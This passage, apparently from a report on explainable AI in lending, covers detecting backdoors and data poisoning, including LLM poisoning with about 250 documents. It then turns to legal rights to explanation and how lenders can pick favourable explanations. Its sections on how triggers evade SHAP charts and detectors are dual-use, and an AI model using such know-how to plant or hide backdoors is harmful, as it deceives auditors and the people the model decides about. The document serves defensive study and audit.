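Most methods that use explanations to find a backdoor start from something suspicious, such as an input that contains the trigger or the poisoned records themselves. A bank checking a new model before deployment may have neither. It can explain the model's decisions on thousands of ordinary applications, but those explanations are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

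### How averaging hides a trigger

Averaged SHAP values can hide effects that are large but rare, as in the earlier example of ten applicants in a thousand. A trigger can be much rarer. Suppose it adds 4 points to a model's score and occurs in 0.1% of inputs, independently of everything else. On average it contributes 0.004 points, so its SHAP values are

- 4 − 0.004 = 3.996 for an input with the trigger;
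- 0 − 0.004 = −0.004 for an input without it.

Without the minus signs, the average over all inputs is

0.001 × 3.996 + 0.999 × 0.004 ≈ 0.008

In the bank's small model, a missed payment had an average of 1.5, so its bar would be nearly 190 times as long as the trigger's. SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, a chart with one dot per record, orders features by this same average and shows only the top ten by default, according to its documentation. In a model with dozens of features, the trigger probably wouldn't appear.

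The documentation also gives the option of ordering features by their largest absolute value. The trigger, at 3.996, would then rank near the top if the sample included at least one input that contains it. The chance of that is about 10% for a random sample of 100 inputs and 63% for 1,000. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

Even these chances exist only if the trigger already occurs in normal use. An attacker can wait to use the trigger until the bank has deployed the model. No past application then contains it, so its SHAP value is zero for all of them and no way of sorting the chart will reveal it.

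In images, a trigger has no column of its own, and it may appear in a different place each time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) offers a partial solution. The software divides each image into named parts, such as "mane" or "hooves", and calculates the average saliency within each part. It then averages each part's score over only the images that contain it, so being rare doesn't lower a part's average. In a test with watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs, the watermark had the highest average, 0.0135, followed by the mane at 0.0051.

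The method finds only what the segmentation software can detect and name. It also needs some images that contain the watermark.

### How few poisoned documents a language model needs

Poisoned data can be much rarer than one input in a thousand. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack didn't work with 100 documents. But 250 were enough even for the largest models, which learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

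In the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the other documents were about the same length, roughly one in 600,000 was poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes these as simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened one type.

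Newer results suggest that a model's size may still matter after that later training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers added text that made models favour one answer over another. At first, the effect was about equally strong in small and large models. After training to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. This experiment measured a general preference, so a rare trigger may behave differently. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far its training has progressed.

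### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Explanations of ordinary inputs could still be useful if a faulty model's explanations looked odd even without the trigger. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used spurious signals, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task.

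Researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and to recognise dog breeds. They gave the training images for one class a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag.

To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. They then measured how often the network switched to the class that went with the signal. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time. A normal network had to switch less than 10% of the time for all three signals and every class.

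The researchers then compared heatmaps, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and random ones score close to 0. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They measured three things:

- For a known signal, they compared a faulty network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High similarity is good.
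- For an unknown signal, they compared the faulty and normal networks' maps of images without the signal. High similarity is bad, because an engineer would have nothing to notice.
- For false alarms, they compared a normal network's map of an image containing the signal with the ideal map for a faulty one. High similarity is bad here too.

These are the results for bone age.

| Measure | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
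|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tag (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known blur (higher is better) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown tag (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm for the tag (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when it was present, but none did so for the blur. This is unsurprising, because a heatmap can show at most that the background matters, not that it matters because it is blurred.

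The methods also often marked the tag in networks that didn't use it. For dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of faulty networks (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted couldn't tell whether the network was normal or faulty. Adding the tag to other images would show which it was, as it did for the researchers, but an engineer can only do this after thinking of the tag.

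Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal a signal nobody is looking for. Yet for every method except guided backpropagation, the similarity between faulty and normal networks' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks, so the maps differed considerably. An engineer might still not notice a problem, because they would have no normal network to compare the faulty one with. Two normal networks trained from different random seeds might also produce different maps.

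### Explanations based on concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on a concept that a person has chosen, such as a hospital tag or a visible wrist. The person collects images that show the concept. TCAV finds the direction in the network's activations that separates these images from others, then measures how the score for a class changes along that direction.

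TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as parts of the hand, the results didn't differ significantly between faulty and normal networks. Another method tries to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

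If the real cause is missing from a list of concepts, an explanation built from that list can overstate the influence of the concepts on it. In an experiment in *Hide and Seek* (2026), researchers put coloured blocks in a growing share of the training images, so that classifiers relied less and less on what the images showed. One surrogate model built from a list of concepts should therefore have given those concepts less weight. On a dataset of faces it tended to give them more, with a sharp rise when every training image had a block. On a second dataset the trend was weaker and could have been due to chance.

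The last type of explanation that Adebayo and colleagues tested lists the training images that most influenced an output. For a tagged X-ray, a faulty network's list contained more tagged images than a normal network's. Again, someone has to choose a tagged X-ray to see this difference.

### Two hundred people judge a faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess dog-breed models. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, while 52 were unfamiliar with the subject. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that the models might rely on spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

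| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People rejected the faulty model only when they saw the concept scores and knew about possible spurious signals. Those who were warned about such signals but saw no explanation gave the faulty model a higher median rating than the normal one.

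The explanations had some effect on people who hadn't been told about the trigger. They gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. For influential training images, the lower rating probably reflects general doubt, because the normal model also got a 3. With heatmaps or concepts, people rated the faulty model lower than the normal one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company might well deploy a model that its reviewers felt neutral about.

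These results apply to data poisoning only by analogy. The researchers planted the signals, as an attacker would plant a trigger, but they weren't trying to avoid detection. An attacker could choose something less conspicuous than a hospital tag and put it in far fewer images. Unknown triggers are therefore probably at least as hard to find as these signals, though the experiment didn't test this.

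### A difference that software can detect

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this pessimistic conclusion, first by criticising the similarity measures. They constructed ideal heatmaps and others made of pure noise. On Adebayo and colleagues' measure for known signals, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the measure for unknown signals, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996. An analyst who saw only these scores might not realise that one of the methods was useless. This also weakens the evidence for false alarms, which rests on the same kind of comparison.

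Cardozo and colleagues propose a different test.

1. Train 100 faulty models and 100 normal ones for each planted signal.
2. Calculate explanations for 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model produced it.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

The method's score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ideal heatmaps scored 0.823 and the noise 0.512.

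Cardozo and colleagues then tested real explanation methods on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the planted signal. The classifier's overall accuracy ranged from 57% to 100%. The most surprising results came from images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it. On one dataset, the classifier used heatmaps of these images to identify whether the model was faulty with at least 98% accuracy. On the other, its accuracy was only 59% to 69%. The researchers could see nothing in the more revealing heatmaps that would alert a person.

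A model's fault can therefore leave traces in explanations of ordinary images that don't contain the trigger. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly the same fault, so the people who built it already knew the trigger. A bank that knew enough to train those models could simply test for the trigger. The experiment doesn't show whether a classifier trained on squares and stripes would recognise a model that relies on something else.

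### Later attempts to find unknown signals

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag in the horse photographs by grouping heatmaps, a method that doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular signal. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it under harder conditions, with little data and very few images in which the signal and the label didn't occur together. It performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size.

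Explanations were more useful for repairing a model. In the same study, correction methods that used them generally worked better than those that didn't. But most of the correction methods needed to know which images contained the signal. *Mask of Truth*, a paper on medical images, also notes that techniques for detecting and reducing bias often rely on prior knowledge of it.

Hinns and Martens also point out that heatmaps are grouped mainly by where the heat is, so a watermark whose position varies between images may produce several small groups instead of one obvious one.

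### Checking where the data came from

A bank can reduce the risk of poisoning without knowing what a trigger might look like. It can log where each training record came from, who labelled it and who has changed it. If one supplier turns out to be untrustworthy, the bank can remove that supplier's records and retrain the model.

The bank can also use these records of origin to train a model without one supplier's data, then compare the model's predictions with that supplier's labels. If the supplier added a trigger to bad loans and labelled them "repaid", a model that never learned the trigger should classify many of them as bad. Someone still has to examine the mismatches, since most will probably be honest mistakes or unusual borrowers. The test also fails if the poisoned records have correct labels, as in some attacks.

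Training data is much harder to trace to its origin when a language model learns from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Souly and colleagues recommend more research on filtering data before training and detecting backdoors afterwards. They also point out that the smaller datasets used in later training often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

### Searching for the trigger

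Software can try to construct a trigger without first seeing an input that contains it. For images, it looks for a small change that makes the model give the same answer whatever the image shows. If changing a few pixels is enough, the model may have a backdoor, because an ordinary model should need a large change. The defender doesn't have to suspect a particular pattern, but does have to assume what kind of pattern the trigger is.

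That assumption fails for a semantic backdoor, in which the trigger is a kind of natural input instead of an added mark. For example, someone could train a horse-recognition network to label pictures of fruit as "horse" too. No small patch makes the network label other pictures "horse", so a search for such a patch finds nothing.

### Comparing a model with others

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, look for semantic backdoors by comparing models. They imagine a consumer-protection authority that secretly tests a company selling machine-learning training. The company receives a dataset and exact instructions from the authority and returns a trained model.

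1. The authority uses the same data and instructions to train 14 clean models of its own.
2. It also trains 14 models with various semantic backdoors, without knowing which backdoor the company might use.
3. It runs the company's model and the clean models on the same images and measures how much their outputs differ.
4. If the typical difference is above a threshold, it reports a backdoor. The authority sets this threshold using its own 28 models.

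Berta and colleagues score a detector by adding the share of backdoored models it detects to the share of clean models it correctly passes, then subtracting 1. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The table compares their method, which uses ordinary test images, with K-Arm, a program that searches for small triggers. Some of the models were trained adversarially, using images slightly altered to cause mistakes.

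| Photographs and type of training | Comparing models | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Imagenette, standard | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A score of 0.86 means the method classified 26 of 28 models correctly. None of the test images contained the trigger, so learning the backdoor must also have changed the models' outputs for ordinary images. Cardozo and colleagues found similar traces in heatmaps. Unlike theirs, Berta and colleagues' reference models didn't need to have the same backdoor as the model being tested.

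The method did worse on a dataset of faces, scoring 0.50 with ordinary test images and 0.71 with the best choice of images. It also did worse when some of the backdoored models had been trained further to make their outputs resemble a clean model's. In a mixed test that included such models, it scored 0.48 with ordinary images, even when it used 180 reference models.

Images generated from the suspect model raised this to 0.72. The software creates images that the model confidently assigns to a class but that differ from the real examples of that class. One model had a backdoor that labelled fruit and vegetables as horses, and some of the "horses" generated from it looked like fruit. Such a picture could give an inspector a strong hint about the backdoor even if they hadn't already suspected fruit.

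To train the reference models, the authority needs the complete clean dataset and the training instructions, so it can't use the method on models that a company trained on its own private data. Preparing the reference models takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model, but the authority can reuse them for further tests as long as the task stays secret. A large difference doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because a company that cut the training short to save money could also fail the test. A company that passes has shown only that it returned a clean model for this task.

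## Explanations as evidence in audits, appeals and law

A refused applicant usually can't run the bank's model, and a judge rarely has the time or skill to do it. Both have to decide how much weight to give an explanation from the bank, which has an interest in the outcome. The law helps somewhat, but different laws require different things of an explanation. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derive separate requirements for explanation methods from data protection law, product liability law and the duties of company managers (*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, 2024).

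### The right to an explanation in EU data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. An affected person can ask for human review, contest the decision, and request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding introductory passage.

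The EU's highest court has since settled much of this in two cases about credit scores. In one, SCHUFA (December 2023), it held that a score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it decisively (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). A lender therefore can't avoid the rules by buying scores from another company.

The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile-phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet Austria to disclose its formula, the customer's values and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The law firm Stibbe, in *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”*,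 doubts that such details would help the customer understand the result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard in a February 2025 judgment, which its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Neither handing over an algorithm nor describing every step in detail is enough, as the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF notes. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give them to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

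### The AI Act and consumer credit

Two articles of the EU's AI Act also concern explanations. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and limitations. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that developers owe this duty to the organisations using their systems. It directly benefits a bank that buys a model, but not an applicant the bank refuses.

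Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The two articles have different starting dates. An amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed Article 13 for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. It didn't postpone Article 86, which has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But it did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender might argue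 that nobody can rely on Article 86 until those rules apply too.

This uncertainty may matter little to borrowers, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive already provides this right for loans. Article 18(8) of that directive entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of any automated processing. The right applies even if the automated part only contributes to the assessment. But "logic" could mean anything from a statement that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas.

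### Specific reasons in the United States

American borrowers have a narrower but more concrete right, which dates from the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, however complex the model it used. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

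The official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender's reasons for refusing credit must relate to factors the scoring system actually used. It accepts several ways of choosing those reasons. For example, the lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. These methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

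### What a SHAP chart leaves out

A SHAP chart alone satisfies none of these laws. In the bank's small model, f = 2A + B + 2AB, an applicant with a missed payment and a low income gets 5 points. The chart shows 1.75 for the missed payment and 1.25 for the income, but not how many points lead to a refusal.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone with 4 points or more. Without the missed payment the applicant would have 1 point, and with a higher income they would have 2, so either change would be enough to get the loan. If the bank instead refuses anyone with 1.5 points or more, only removing the missed payment would be enough. The chart is identical in both cases, so the applicant can't learn from it how different data would have changed the result, which is the information the EU court suggested providing.

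The chart also doesn't show whether a loan officer reviewed the score, although Article 86 covers the system's role in the whole procedure. Under Article 13, the bank needs to know how accurate the model is and where it fails. A SHAP chart comes closest to satisfying the American rules, since a lender could list the features with the longest bars. But the conditional version of SHAP can give a large value to a feature the model doesn't use, and such a feature can't be a valid reason for refusal.

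### When the lender chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, by Bordt, Finck and colleagues, distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial uses of explanations. Engineers debugging a model use explanations cooperatively, because they all want to find the bug. A bank that refuses a loan has a reason to prefer an explanation that is difficult to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the refusal.

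People who explain their decisions to the same colleagues for years have a reason to be truthful, because they lose trust if somebody catches them lying. A refused applicant may get only one explanation and have no way to check it.

According to Bordt and colleagues, a complex model has no single true reason for its output. The bank can therefore choose from many defensible explanations by varying the method, its settings, the reference data or the model itself. The interventional SHAP values below, from the bank's small model, show how the explanation for the same applicant changes across three reference groups.

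| Reference group | Average output | Missed payment | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Applicants who missed a payment | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Applicants with a low income | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Every row is correct. A feature gets a score of zero if the applicant has the same value as everyone in the reference group. A bank could reasonably say it compares applicants with others in a similar position, but if "similar" means low income, income disappears from the explanation.

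Bordt and colleagues found such differences in public datasets. They explained one model's income prediction for one person in four ways. One SHAP method scored the first feature highly, while a counterfactual method put the most weight on the ninth. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 possible counterfactual explanations. For a typical person whom two models treated alike, fewer than half of one model's counterfactuals also worked for the other.

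Researchers trained a classifier on breast-cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. The SHAP charts for the two were hard to tell apart. A believable chart is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything useful.

Some of these examples compare methods that measure different things, so the disagreement is less surprising. Bordt and colleagues reply that this is the problem, because the bank can decide what to measure. Their examples show how much choice a lender has, but not how often lenders abuse it.

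### Fixed methods, disclosure and outside access

A regulator could remove much of this freedom by requiring every lender to use the same method, settings and type of reference group. Even without such a rule, a bank could commit to its choices before it receives any applications, so that it couldn't pick a different row of the table for each applicant.

Requiring a standard explanation method still leaves open the choice of model. As models 5A and 5B showed earlier, two models can treat each real applicant the same way but have completely different SHAP values. A standard method can also consistently omit the information that applicants need. If every lender had to use SHAP, no applicant would learn from the chart what change would have led to a loan.

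A stronger remedy is to let an examiner inspect the model, the code and the training data. The examiner can then check whether the bank calculated its explanations properly and with sensible settings. But Bordt and colleagues point out that the examiner still has no correct explanation to compare the bank's with. It's also hard to argue that a bank should have trained a different model if the one it chose performs well.

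They add that an examiner who can run the model doesn't need the bank's explanations. To look for discrimination, for example, the examiner can choose a set of records, run them through the model and compare the refusal rates of different groups. This is more reliable than asking the bank to explain its own conduct. But researchers still don't know which legal requirements an examiner can check this way, and tests will miss a hidden trigger unless they include it.

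The bank's explanation is more useful in a dispute about a single refusal, because the examiner can test it. If the bank says that a missed payment decided the outcome, the examiner can remove the missed payment and run the model again. Outside access to the model therefore answers the objection better than a standard method does, but only if the bank's explanation is specific enough for a test to disprove it.

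Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is also sceptical. Its January 2025 white paper, which BSI summarises in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), is partly for experts working on how to apply the AI Act. BSI considers post-hoc explanations useful for research and for improving models, but calls their secure and reliable use in official assessments and consumer protection "questionable". The problems include that methods disagree and that people can deliberately manipulate explanations, according to *BSI* (2025), a summary by the industry network Silicon Saxony.

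BSI has also published a catalogue of almost 100 criteria for testing AI systems in finance, which the consultancy d-fine describes in *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*. The criteria cover security, robustness and fairness as well as transparency, so an assessor using the catalogue would need much more evidence than a set of explanations.

### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

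Someone refused a loan may want an explanation to improve their next application or to challenge the decision, and these purposes can require different information. If a bank tells a 55-year-old that their age contributed 40% to the refusal, they can't use that to improve their next application, but they may have grounds for a discrimination complaint. Advice to cancel a credit card might help them get a loan later, but it doesn't give them grounds to challenge the refusal.

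Górski argues that technical explanations usually serve neither purpose well, because developers designed them for other developers. Applicants need a justification, meaning the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them to the decision. We expect judges to give reasons that we can appeal against, not to describe what happened in their brains. A judge who relies on an expert can't just reply that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

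In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, officials relied on opaque risk assessments that contributed to discrimination against families, and they could give no reasons beyond these assessments. Requiring them to justify each decision might have exposed this sooner.

However, a justification can also protect a model from scrutiny. Górski cites Loomis, in which American courts accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, the model that predicts re-arrest, because the decision had a separate rationale. Similarly, a bank could write a persuasive letter about an applicant's debts even if its model had relied on their postcode. The EU court's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" guards against this, so the applicant needs a justification that matches the model's calculation.

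Górski's argument rests on legal analysis and on earlier studies in which lawyers struggled to use technical explanations. It doesn't include an experiment on refused borrowers, so we don't know whether justifications would lead to more successful appeals. Xuan and colleagues found that people often misread SHAP charts, which gives some support to the first half of the argument, because an applicant who misreads a chart may base an appeal on something it doesn't show.

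### How much detail to reveal

Detailed outputs help users notice when a model is behaving strangely, but they also help attackers study it. An attacker who sees an exact risk score can learn from every small change to an application, but learns much less if the only output is "refused". The National Cyber Security Centre warns that withholding scores makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them, since some techniques need only the final decision.

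The Centre advises matching the detail to each user's role. For users who need some transparency but whom the organisation doesn't fully trust, it suggests a summary or a picture instead of raw numbers. If these users need numbers, the organisation can round them or limit how often each person can request them. The organisation should also log unusual patterns of requests, because many attacks involve running a model repeatedly.

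A bank can't use this advice to deny applicants information they are legally entitled to. It can explain how it used an applicant's data without publishing the whole model. If it claims that even this explanation would reveal a trade secret, a supervisory authority or a court can see the details and decide, under the EU court's procedure.

### A file for the refused applicant

The applicant with a risk score of 0.794 needs a short letter, but the bank should keep a longer file in case someone challenges the refusal. No law prescribes the following format, and the entries are invented to show what would let an outsider check the bank's explanation.

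| Entry | What the bank might record |
|---|---|
| Decision | The model's version, the applicant's data, the score of 0.794, the cut-off of 0.5 and the loan officer's part in the refusal |
| Relevance | Why the bank uses each kind of data to judge whether people can repay |
| Method and settings | Interventional SHAP, the software release and 1,000 random orders of the features |
| Reference data | 500 random applications from the previous year, with the reason for choosing them |
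| Stability | A missed payment had the highest score in 19 of 25 retrained models |
| Known failures | The method gives unreliable rankings for income and existing debt, which overlap |
| Claim | Without the recent missed payment, the bank would have lent |
| Test | The same model gives 0.46 after removal of the missed payment |

The relevance entry provides part of the justification Górski asks for. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. SHAP can't establish that a feature meets this requirement, so a person has to make that argument.

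To document the known failures of its explanation method, the bank can test the method on an artificial lending model whose rule it knows. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) argues that researchers don't evaluate current methods against objective standards of correctness, and recommends tests on data with known answers. Bad results on the artificial model are a clear warning, though good results don't guarantee that the method will work on the real one.

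The last two entries matter most in an appeal. To test its claim, the bank removes the missed payment from the applicant's record. It also has to change any related fields, such as the total number of missed payments, to keep the record consistent. The new score of 0.46 is below the cut-off, so the claim is true of this model. If the score had been 0.55, the claim would have been false, however long the bar for missed payments was in the SHAP chart.

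The bank should test other changes that the applicant is likely to consider. If raising their income to the average gives a score of 0.58, the letter can say that the missed payment made the difference and that an average income alone would not have been enough. It shouldn't say that no increase in income would have helped, because the bank tested only one.

If the applicant did make the payment on time, they can respond to this letter by sending proof and asking for a correction. If they accept the record, they know why the bank refused them, but the bank can't promise to lend once the missed payment is no longer on file. It may have retrained the model by then, and the National Cyber Security Centre advises treating a retrained model as a new one. The stability entry gives some idea of how much the reasons might change.

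Nobody can repeat the test if the bank has deleted the model. The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to consider how long they may need to explain or defend their past actions, and whether they will need the old model's weights, the training data or security logs to do so. It also recommends storing a secure hash of each model, a short value computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. An examiner can use the hash recorded at the time of the refusal to confirm that the bank has supplied the right model, then enter the applicant's data and see whether the score is still 0.794.
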